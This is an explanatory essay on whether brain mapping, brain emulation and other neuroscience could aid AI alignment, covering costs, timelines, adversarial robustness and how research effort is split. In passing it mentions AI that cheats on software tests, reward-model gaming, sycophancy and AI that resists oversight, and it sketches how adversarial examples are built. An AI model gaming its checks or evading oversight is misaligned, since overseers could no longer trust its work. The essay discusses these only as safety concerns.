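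*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of the work needed to map a complete mouse brain. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

Proofreading costs so much because mouse neurons have long, complicated branches. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fruit fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, correcting a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people a full year. Schons estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, which suggests that even the Wellcome figure may be too low.

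In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER judges whether the result looks like a real neuron. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would lower the Wellcome estimate of proofreading costs to roughly $90–260 million.

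Marblestone and Payne expect a mouse map to cost about $30 million. Even if proofreading were free, imaging would have to become seven to ten times cheaper to reach that figure. The Wellcome estimate for imaging alone is larger than their budget for all five brains.

They hope to get there by replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes. Synapses are normally too small for light microscopes to show clearly, but researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells until the tissue is up to twenty times its original size. E11 Bio adds what it calls protein barcodes. Each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins and so appears in its own colour, which makes the software less likely to confuse it with its neighbours. Light microscopes can also show which receptors and signalling molecules a cell has, while electron microscopes produce only greyscale images. That matters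 for the hypothalamus, where much of the signalling relies on neuropeptides.

| Estimate for a mouse map | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | up to 17 years |
| Schons, 2026 | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions for the first, tens of millions for later ones | about 5 years |
| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | about $30 million, averaged over five brains | 2 years for the first |

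Schons gives both figures for a first map in the same essay, and the higher one already assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. Five maps would cost $200 million if the first cost $100 million and the other four cost $25 million each, or $300 million if the first cost $200 million. Marblestone and Payne's budget is therefore probably too low, perhaps by half, but a few years ago the gap would have been billions of dollars.

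Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. E11 Bio hopes its barcodes will make such maps feasible in the coming years. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, wants to map a human brain and then emulate it. Byrnes wrote in late 2024 that Eon was far more optimistic about its timeline than anyone else he knew of. He hoped it would succeed in mapping the brain but doubted that the emulation would work.

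### A map still needs a theory

Byrnes is doubtful because a connectome leaves out information such as how strongly each cell responds, which genes are active, and where neuropeptides drift after a cell releases them. E11's labels could supply some of this, but he thinks more measurement won't be enough unless researchers also understand what they are measuring.

He argues that to understand part of a brain well enough to simulate it, researchers need good data, an idea of what that part is for, a plausible algorithm that would do the job, and enough time to fit these together. For loneliness, the purpose might be to keep a mouse with its group. The algorithm might keep a running total of time spent alone and make company more rewarding as the total grows. A researcher with that idea could search a map for cells that slowly accumulate a signal and connect to reward circuits. Without it, she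 wouldn't know which of the 70 million neurons to look at first. Byrnes made the same point in the LessWrong exchange, where he wrote that a connectome doesn't by itself show which cells are responsible for compassion.

He compares copying without understanding to simulating an old video game one transistor at a time. He says the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 game Pong that way in real time. But a programmer who knows the rules can write a version for any phone.

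The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite view in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that appears in Byrnes's post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson argued that scientists will eventually understand how brain cells process signals, because the cells are small and made of ordinary atoms. He concluded that engineers will eventually emulate whole brains, since they can emulate any signal processing they understand and a brain is the sum of its cells. That may well be true, but his argument also requires scientists to understand the cells first, and he gives no reason to expect this by 2036.

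### Copying a person instead

Emulating a kind person's brain would not require a theory of compassion. A faithful enough copy running on a computer should be kind too, because it would have the same innate drives and lifetime of learning. We also have far more experience judging people than judging artificial minds. Supporters imagine running many copies at high speed, giving them centuries of subjective time to work on alignment. Governments could permit emulations and ban other kinds of superhuman AI.

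*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of about 20 years of progress, is the standard reference on how close we are to emulating a whole brain. It distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs. An LLM that writes like a person is a simulation in this sense. An emulation must at least include roughly all of the brain's neurons, with their different types and an accurate map of their synapses, and work at the speed of individual electrical pulses.

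An emulation therefore requires scientists to record the brain's activity, map its wiring, and build a computer model that combines the two. Modellers use the recordings, which show how each neuron responds to its inputs, to set the parameters of their equations. The recordings have to come from a living animal and mapping destroys the brain, so scientists have to record first.

Nobody has recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. The closest attempts cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch every pulse. Maps and models have got further in small animals than in mammals:

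| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about ten complete maps | moves and senses in a virtual world |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | complete | covers the brain and predicts some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | all neurons, but with mostly guessed wiring |

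In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated a human brain as 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

The summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The worm is good evidence for this. Schons notes that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no convincing worm emulation decades after scientists finished the first map.

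Recording will be even harder in mammals. To sample each of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second, an instrument would have to collect 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical methods sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second, or 1/700 of what is needed. According to the report's summary, the capacity to collect data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a 700-fold improvement would take about 40 years.

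Schons proposes getting around this by inferring what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which researchers can measure in dead tissue. He calls the approach speculative, but his dates for mammals depend on it because he doesn't expect anyone to record a whole mammal brain in the near term.

Mapping has also become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows a trend towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a mouse map at $70 million and a human one at $86 billion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. Even the $1 forecast is ambitious, since proofreading a single rodent neuron still costs about $1,000. For mice, the price would have to fall a thousandfold in about four years, whereas it fell by a factor of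 about 165 from the first worm map to the recent fly maps.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. The Allen Institute in Seattle gave the same range in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report, so this isn't independent support. Schons suggests that emulating a mouse would cost about $1 billion and happen some time in the 2030s, and that emulating a human would cost tens of billions of dollars and happen in the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that either project could cost ten times as much and take longer, by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human.

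He doesn't expect AI to shorten this timeline much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast work on brain tissue can go. He took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but he is now less sure it would, because AI is moving so fast.

Researchers could still use a fly emulation in the early 2030s to learn how much data a working copy needs and which details they can leave out, but the emulation wouldn't contain any person's values.

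### Whether emulation could come in time

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, accepts Schons's dates and predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. On that timeline, a human emulation would come too late to help build the first AGI safely.

The memo also estimates how soon an emulation could follow AGI, which might speed up the remaining work. Even a superhuman AI would have to wait for living neurons to mature in a dish, which takes one to three months per batch. The author allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Most of these steps have to happen in order. The total would be about six months if everything worked the first time, but the author thinks more than a year is more likely.

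The emulation would also be very expensive to run. By the memo's estimate, each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $40,000 an hour in the central case. The person could think at up to five times normal speed, so an hour of thought would cost at least $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and an AI system would probably cost less. A plan to run thousands of trusted researchers at high speed makes little sense at these prices.

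The author therefore sees only one situation in which early investment could matter much. Governments would have to stop the development of more powerful AI and keep it stopped until emulations were ready. Suppose this moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations need T months, and investment today brings them forward by Δ months. The investment makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the chance of that is roughly

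hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a maximum of 0.9%. Since the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly the right length, the memo uses 0.3% instead. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that a moratorium is politically possible, and a 10-percentage-point cut in existential risk if both hold and the emulations arrive in time:

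0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million, and the author concludes that the money probably isn't worth spending. The inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If both 10% chances were 30%, the reduction would be nine times larger. The author wrote the memo with help from the LLM Claude, which produced most of the appendices, including the details of the computing costs. But the timing argument doesn't depend on these calculations. A commenter agreed that emulation is unlikely to reduce the risk from AGI and is a poor use of money.

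The memo's conclusion applies differently to brain maps. The memo accepts that if neuroscience can teach us something useful about reward circuits, researchers will learn it long before they finish an emulation. A map of a mouse brain could help with that in the early 2030s, whether or not anyone ever emulates a human brain.

### Whether emulation research could do harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a true human emulation would be enormously valuable, but objects that researchers would learn to copy parts of the brain, such as the rules by which cortical neurons learn, before they could copy a whole one. AI companies could take those rules and fill in everything else with ordinary machine learning, since they don't need the result to be human. The paper argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, and that most projects would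 end up in that range.

The same argument counts against filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning. A model trained to match human behaviour for 30 seconds could drift away from it over the following hours, because it would be learning in ways that no human does. It might stay clever while losing the human motives that were the reason for building it. Schons's plan to infer neural activity from structure could have the same problem if the inferences were poor.

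The harm may not be large. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. The critic agrees that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. If so, the danger would grow as emulation research began to succeed, and an estimate based on past progress would miss this.

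Byrnes agrees with the critic about most emulation projects. He makes an exception for connectomes because they would mainly help answer the question of what an AI should find rewarding. He thinks companies can build AGI without answering that question, so nobody will answer it unless somebody deliberately tries.

The critic replied that research on rewards is probably safe, but that this is partly why it won't work, because it avoids the hard question of how an intelligent mind keeps its values while it learns and changes itself. Byrnes thinks a guarantee of stable values is too much to ask. Nobody can guarantee what the next generation of humans will value either, and we try to raise them with good dispositions and leave the decisions to them. He would be content to do the same with an AI.

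They also disagree about how long AGI could be delayed. The critic believes that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably, and would give up nearly any research that might bring it closer. The critic argues that funders have often paid for "safety" work that sped up AI, so they shouldn't trust their own judgement about which projects are exceptions. Byrnes thinks a long delay is very unlikely. He expects that each available plan will probably fail, and he would accept a small risk of speeding up AI for a good chance of learning how social drives work.

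They disagree less about connectomes. The critic says the argument wasn't mainly about projects that only map wiring, and is unsure whether such a map would help AI companies, particularly a map of the human cortex. None of Marblestone and Payne's five brains is human. A project could reduce the risk further by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would also be cheaper. But many of the fibres entering those regions come from the amygdala and cortex, and a partial map couldn't show which cells they started from. Byrnes's theory predicts that some of those cells are thought assessors, so researchers would lose part of the evidence they most need to test it.

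## The case for other targets: perception, brain data and interpretability

Some brain research could make AI safer even if nobody finds the circuits for compassion. People can recognise objects in conditions they've never encountered, and they usually understand what somebody meant by a vague request. Engineers might copy these abilities, or train AI directly on recordings of people's brains. They can also apply neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to AI networks.

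The fullest survey of these ideas comes from Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap they revised in April 2025. It divides AI safety into three problems: robustness (coping safely with unexpected inputs), specification (giving a system the goals people intended) and assurance (checking that it works as intended). It assesses eight ways neuroscience might help:

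- copy the robustness of the brain's sensory systems
- fine-tune AI on brain recordings
- infer the objectives that the brain's learning systems optimise
- use neuroscience methods to interpret AI networks
- build AI around psychologists' models of human reasoning
- train AI on tasks in the order evolution solved them, from movement to language
- imitate a whole animal or person, using recordings of its brain and behaviour
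- simulate a brain from its wiring and cell biology, which amounts to emulation

The first four questions are narrow enough that researchers could plausibly get useful answers by 2036. Marblestone and Payne are among the roadmap's 15 authors, and several of the others also work for organisations that could do this research, but the roadmap includes weak results as well as promising ones.

### Copying the visual system

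In The Transmitter, Patrick Mineault describes a photograph of his dog Marvin, which an image-recognition network correctly labels a chihuahua. Add noise too faint for a person to notice, and the network confidently labels Marvin a microwave. To make an adversarial example like this, an attacker looks for the change τ that does the most damage:

maximise error(f(x + τ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

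Here x is the image, f is the network and y is the correct label. A standard limit for photographs is ε = 4/255, or four of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. Attackers can also fool LLMs and superhuman Go programs with specially designed inputs. These attacks become more dangerous as AI systems start to drive cars and operate computers.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. This takes a lot of computing. Mineault and colleagues note that the most robust networks for small images took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. They ask how the brain's visual system represents images so robustly, and whether a network could learn to do the same from recordings of brain activity.

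The main tool would be a sensory digital twin, a network that predicts how each neuron in a visual area responds to an image. One shared part of the network processes the image, and a small set of weights for each neuron converts the result into a predicted response. Across ten studies, Mineault and colleagues found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time t:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

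Accuracy is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the twin explains, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a and c are constants that differ between brain areas. The roadmap estimates that a twin would reach 80% accuracy after 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of a macaque monkey's cortex, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in a later macaque area. One electrode session lasts 3–4 hours, but researchers can combine data from many animals. When the part of the model shared between animals had already been trained on eight mice, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave the same accuracy that would otherwise take 76 minutes. The roadmap therefore calls good twins of mouse and macaque visual neurons feasible with current technology, and twins of human neurons more speculative.

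A digital twin can accurately predict brain responses to ordinary images without being robust. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that imperceptible noise could easily mislead network models that predicted brain responses well. Models built on adversarially trained networks were much harder to mislead, though they predicted ordinary responses about equally well. To build a robust twin, researchers would probably have to record how real neurons respond to adversarial images, which Mineault and colleagues identify as a bottleneck.

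### Whether brain data beats ordinary defences

When the roadmap came out, its authors knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate neural activity at scale and then attacked it. Researchers had instead trained networks to label images and match brain activity at the same time:

loss = labelling error + λ × mismatch with the brain

Training reduces this loss, and λ sets how much the brain data counts. In one experiment, the data were the responses to 2,880 images of 188 neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. The brain data raised accuracy under attack by 20.9% over the baseline, and by 11.1% on an unfamiliar set of photographs. But these attacks were very weak. The first attack changed each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness step, about a sixteenth of the standard limit.

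Human brain data can also help make networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match activity in one of seven human visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to earlier ones. Matching random signals, or the brain's responses to the wrong images, didn't give the same benefit, so the content of the brain activity seems to matter.

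Shao and colleagues then tried to find out why. The more robust networks relied more on a middle range of visual detail that people also use to recognise objects (correlation 0.98). But when they trained ordinary networks to favour that range, robustness didn't improve and sometimes fell. Favouring coarse shapes helped only a little. So engineers can't yet replace the brain data with a simple rule about which details to use.

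Developers would also want to know whether brain data improves on adversarial training, but most of the experiments in the roadmap compare it only with undefended networks. Mineault and colleagues ran a small simulation with an adversarially trained network standing in for the brain. With the least training data, a new network that learned only from labels scored 45% under attack. Matching the stand-in's internal activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the methods added at most 1%, which developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing. In a second simulation, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as the stand-in's activity became noisier, and real brain recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from brain data to robustness "rather narrow" and are more hopeful that understanding the visual system will inspire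 a new training method.

Brain data may still be useful, because adversarial training doesn't give a network human categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained classifiers. The best one labelled 62% of photographs correctly under a strong attack at the standard limit. The researchers generated 1,008 images on which two classifiers disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

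Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because two classifiers disagreed about each image and a person could agree with only one of them. A fairer test used 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Running the same test on a network trained with brain data would take little effort and would show whether the brain data narrows that gap. If it did, developers could add the mismatch term when they train vision systems for robots or computer-using agents.

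### Training AI on brain recordings

Companies already train LLMs on people's choices, but a choice doesn't show how the person made it, and a brain recording might. Mineault and colleagues suggest using recordings for moral judgement, social intuition and states that people may hide, such as malice or sycophancy. The recordings would help only if they contain useful information that people's answers leave out.

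The best-developed experiments use speech models and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanning method that measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers feed a model the same audio that a person heard in the scanner, average the model's outputs, and use an added layer to predict the activity in each block. Training then reduces

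loss = ‖predicted activity − measured activity‖²

by adjusting both the added layer and much of the original model. In that work each participant needed a separate model. Later the same year, researchers trained on several people's data together, in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025). Their models generalised well across individuals and also did better on tasks that depend on meaning. An earlier experiment in the roadmap found similar improvements in three families of speech model.

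These gains are real, but they are in language ability, not safety. The roadmap cites one experiment much closer to alignment, in which researchers fine-tuned LLMs on fMRI data from people making moral decisions, but it produced null results. Mineault and colleagues think there may have been too little data. They recommend recording a few people for tens or ideally hundreds of hours each, for instance while playing games such as Diplomacy that involve cooperation and reasoning about other minds.

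That would be expensive, so they also compare how much information different sources provide. They take 10 bits per second as a benchmark for ordinary behaviour. The best speech decoder in their survey, which uses electrodes in the brain, reaches about 13 and fMRI reaches about 7, but ordinary speech conveys about 39. A person who explains her reasoning aloud therefore provides information faster than any human brain recording they list, without surgery or a scanner. These rates measure how fast someone can spell words or pick out images, which may be a poor guide to how much a recording reveals about a moral judgement.

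Brain data is probably worth collecting only for things people can't put into words or won't admit. Even then, there are cheaper alternatives. For example, researchers have asked people to judge which images are most alike and fine-tuned vision models on the answers, and the models then performed better on unfamiliar data.

If the method worked for moral judgement, a developer could train an LLM to predict both people's ratings and their brain responses. That might reduce the reward for answers that raters approve of but privately doubt.

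### Inferring the brain's objectives

Byrnes wants to learn what the brain rewards by studying the circuits that compute those rewards. Researchers could also try to infer the objective behind brain activity and behaviour. A developer could then include the useful parts of that objective in an AI's reward function and leave out aggression and the desire for power.

One method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network most resembles the brain. This has worked well for studying perception but poorly for identifying objectives. Mineault and colleagues plotted how well vision models matched the brain on nine datasets and found almost no improvement over six years. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well in people who spoke only English. Those people couldn't have been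 translating from German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain has the same objective as the network.

A second method uses dopamine. If dopamine neurons report the reward-prediction error δ, a standard reinforcement-learning equation gives the reward:

r = δ + V(before) − γV(after)

V is how much future reward the animal expects, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a mouse meets a companion and the dopamine signal, δ, is 0.5. If γ is 1 and V rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is 0.4. If V rises from 0.1 to 0.5 instead, the reward is 0.1. Because the same signal fits both cases, researchers also need to know what the animal expected to infer the reward.

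Researchers might use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's or animal's rewards from their choices. But this works only in simple settings and can't always distinguish between several plausible rewards. Human rewards also have many components, change with age, and often shrink as a need is met. Mineault and colleagues call the whole approach "promising yet challenging". They want recordings from animals and people making natural decisions about food, company and other innate rewards, since much of the human research uses simple gambling and money tasks.

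Neuroscientists look very unlikely to work out the full human reward function by 2036. A narrower result is plausible, such as a curve showing how much a mouse values company as it spends more time with other mice. A developer could give an AI's reward a curve of the same shape. An AI rewarded for making paper clips, for example, would then gain less from each additional one, and so have less reason to turn everything it could reach into paper clips.

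### Using neuroscience methods on AI

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI network, such as which internal patterns represent a concept or cause a behaviour. Neuroscientists ask similar questions about neurons, but AI researchers can read every weight and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so they don't need brain recordings to answer their questions.

They have already borrowed a lot. Researchers found units in an image network that respond to curves, and measured how each unit's response changed with the angle, as visual neuroscientists do with neurons. They then built a replacement circuit by hand that behaved similarly. LLMs are harder because most units respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which resemble a method from neuroscience, try to separate them by writing the network's activity as

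activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a pattern and nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. Ideally each pattern represents one concept. Researchers strengthened one of these patterns in the LLM Claude, and it kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. A developer could look for patterns linked to deception before releasing a model, and weaken them.

This is the most feasible of the four paths because it already works to some extent. But Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may have already absorbed many of the useful ideas, and they think neuroscience could now learn more from AI interpretability than it has so far. The methods they still consider worth trying include some from the study of brain wiring maps. A funder could support that by paying neuroscientists to work on AI models, which would require no new animal experiments.

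### Reliability and motives

One objection is that most of this would make AI more reliable without giving it better motives. An AI that cheats on software tests already understands them, so better perception wouldn't stop it and might help it cheat.

Mineault and colleagues argue that better models of human perception would help with specification as well as robustness, because an AI that perceives the world differently from us may misunderstand what we ask for. They want engineers to copy only selected human traits, including cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. They don't claim that robustness is enough, and two of their paths aim at motives. The evidence for those two is weaker, since the one moral-judgement experiment they cite found nothing and researchers can't yet tell which objective the brain optimises. Interpretability might reveal a bad motive, but engineers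 would still have to decide what to replace it with.

Robustness can affect an LLM's motives through the reward network, which scores the LLM's answers during training. If the LLM happens to produce bad answers that this network scores highly, training will reinforce them, so a more robust reward network would give the LLM better goals. But the brain-data experiments on robustness tested image labelling, and there isn't much reason to expect visual recordings to help a network score text.

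Companies also have reasons to fix unreliable perception. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a later roadmap from a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists brittle learning as one of three gaps in what AI can do, along with poor physical skills and wasteful use of energy and data. Companies that sell robots or self-driving cars will want to fix brittle learning, so an alignment funder's money would probably make less difference there than in research on moral judgement or social rewards.

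## The case that brain research will come too late or go unused

A brain research project could find what it was looking for and still have no effect on AI, because companies might build systems that can't use the finding or build them before the finding arrives. Even Byrnes, the leading advocate of learning from the brain's social drives, largely paused his neuroscience at the start of 2025 because he felt he was getting less and less out of it.

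### If LLMs are enough

Byrnes expects AGI to learn from rewards the way he thinks a brain does. But before an LLM receives any reward, it has learned from text, in detail, what people consider kind, fair or dishonest.

In Byrnes's theory, the brain needs thought assessors because the neural pattern for "my friend is hurt" has no label. An engineer training an LLM, by contrast, can write "be honest with the user, even when the truth is unwelcome" and have a second LLM score answers against that sentence. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists as a separate research area this approach of writing values and rules in ordinary language and training a model to follow them. The rules may be badly chosen, and the model may learn them badly, but it's hard to see how a circuit diagram of the hypothalamus would fix either problem.

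Marblestone writes in Asterisk that many AI researchers believe a large enough LLM may already know so much that it doesn't need to keep learning, and may predict well without a separate model of the world. He concedes that Byrnes's theory has little to offer in that case.

Neuroscience has also been contributing less to AI. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games. It stored past experiences and replayed them during training, much as the hippocampus seems to, and it learned from errors in its reward predictions, much as dopamine neurons seem to. Marblestone calls this perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that simple methods with huge amounts of computing and data beat carefully designed ones, and by about 2020 many AI researchers agreed with him. The transformer, the network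 design behind LLMs, draws little on neuroscience.

In 2022, 27 prominent AI researchers and neuroscientists, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, called for a return to brain-inspired AI. Their call shows that serious researchers still expected the brain to matter, but it also suggests that brain-inspired methods were not leading the field. In a survey of language-AI researchers around the same time, about 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any problem, while 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results of 2030. LLMs have improved greatly since then with little visible help from either field.

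This record is less damaging than it looks, because replay and dopamine-style prediction errors are both about how a system learns, while Byrnes and Marblestone want to find out what the brain rewards. AI researchers have hardly tried to copy that, so there is no record of either failure or success.

The objection would also be weaker if the successors to LLMs kept learning on the job for months or years. They would need a reward that stayed safe throughout, and a written rule might not be enough, because the system would have a long time to find answers that score well with the judge while breaking the rule. This is a reason to study reward functions, but brain research is only one way to do that.

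### Finishing after the systems exist

If Marblestone and Payne's mapping project started in January 2027, its first mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028. Researchers would then have to test the candidate cells in living animals, work out what the cells compute, write that down as an algorithm and train AI systems with it. Even if this took just three years, engineers would have nothing to use until the end of 2031, about four years after the date Lifland and colleagues most recently forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

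Marblestone warns against overselling the research as a near-term path to alignment, and suggests that neuroscience's lessons for AI may come in "the 2030s and beyond".

Much other safety research has a far shorter deadline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities from a May 2026 meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It says that better tests for dangerous AI capabilities may be critical within several months. A funder who believes that will find it hard to justify a five-year project on mice.

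If AI systems can do expert research by 2029, they could probably analyse a brain map much faster than a human team. Paying people to do that analysis today would then get the answer only slightly sooner.

However, AI can't shorten the time mice take to mature, and people still have to breed the animals, record from them and image the tissue. A funder who expects capable AI soon should therefore pay for the slow physical work first and leave more of the interpretation for later, so that the data are ready when the AI systems are. The plan's obvious weakness is that people would be relying on AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Casper and Mindermann already list a version of this problem among their priorities. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and somebody has to verify the supervising systems.

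### Why Byrnes paused his neuroscience

In November 2024, Byrnes had just published his sketch of how the brain might produce compassion and norm-following. He writes in *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his following year, that he then "sensed diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience" and decided to apply what he knew directly to alignment.

This turned out to be much harder. He points out that a question about the brain definitely has an answer, and that plenty of published experiments usually bear on it. But nobody knows whether a safe design for brain-like AGI exists, and nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it hasn't been invented.

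By the end of 2025 he had two rough plans. In one, engineers would give the AI particular desires, such as to obey the law or to invent a better solar cell. In the other, they would write a reward function based on human social instincts. He thought both plans had severe problems that might be impossible to solve. He also said he didn't yet know what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts, and he planned to work on that question in 2026.

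This is awkward for anyone raising money for brain research. Suppose p is the chance that researchers work out the social circuits in time, and q is the chance that engineers could then use the result to make an AI safe. The research pays off with probability

p × q

With invented values of 0.5 for p and 0.05 for q, the chance of success is 2.5%. Raising p to 0.6 through more laboratory work would bring it to 3%, while raising q by the same amount, to 0.15, would bring it to 7.5%. If Byrnes is right that application is the harder problem, the next dollar probably shouldn't go to laboratory work unless progress on application costs much more.

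Byrnes's experience doesn't show that new experiments would be worthless, though. He is a theorist who works from other people's published studies, and a theorist who has learned most of what he can from existing studies may need new data. He posted part of his neuroscience to-do list in case readers wanted to take up the questions he had dropped, wrote several pieces on social and sexual drives during the pause, and was still arguing for brain wiring maps in 2026.

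Still, if a laboratory identified his "friend" cells tomorrow, that would support one part of his theory, but he would face the same question about what an AGI built that way would do. He can continue to support the laboratory work without thinking that the lack of it is his main obstacle.

### What alignment researchers work on now

Brain research has almost no place in current plans for AI safety. In their executive summary, Casper and Mindermann give top priority to research on preventing and withstanding misuse, making downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling AI that resists oversight. Their priorities by policy area range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety and loss of control, and none involves studying brains. They define alignment to include an AI's goals and values, but note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

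Arb Research did look for brain-inspired work, and found a little. The review covers the year to November 2025 and estimates how many people work on each approach, in full-time equivalents:

| Research area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting LLMs' outputs through further training | more than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering AI networks | 100–200 |
| Making reinforcement learning safer | 20–70 |
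| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |
| Human inductive biases (how people learn traits such as trust and honesty) | 4 |

The review gives Byrnes as its one example of a researcher in brain-like AGI safety and the Astera Institute as the only funder, though it also lists work by a few other people, such as Seth Herd. The last two rows total five to nine people, less than 2% of the number in the first row.

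These are rough estimates. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they warn that an omission isn't strong evidence against the paper or person left out. A small headcount doesn't show that an idea is bad, since several mathematical approaches in the same review have ten people or fewer. The review counts only people doing AI safety research, so a neuroscience laboratory studying loneliness in mice wouldn't appear.

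A good finding could go unused. Neuroscientists may well go on discovering social circuits for their own reasons, but only a handful of people are trying to turn those discoveries into reward functions. Even if they succeed, companies might not use the result. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Byrnes also doubts that companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research.

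### Hedging across possible designs

One reason Byrnes gives for not working on LLMs is that he expects them to stop improving before they reach AGI. He acknowledged in *My AGI safety research* that they hadn't stopped yet, and their progress over the following year didn't support his prediction.

His more diplomatic answer is better. Nobody has built AGI by his definition, so nobody knows what design it will use, and safety researchers should prepare for several. Far fewer people are preparing for the brain-like design.

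A simple model shows how far the current split is from a sensible hedge. Suppose there are N researchers, b is the chance that AGI will be brain-like, and x of the researchers prepare for that case. If each doubling of staff on a problem is equally valuable, the best x is the one that maximises

b log x + (1 − b) log(N − x)

The answer is x = bN, so each design should get a share of the researchers equal to its probability. The current split is 500 people on LLMs and five on brain-like AGI, which would be right if the chance of brain-like AGI were about 1%. If the chance were 10%, about 50 of the 505 should be working on it. The model assumes that progress is equally easy on both problems, and Byrnes's year of slow progress suggests it may not be. But 1% is very low for a question on which experts disagree this much.

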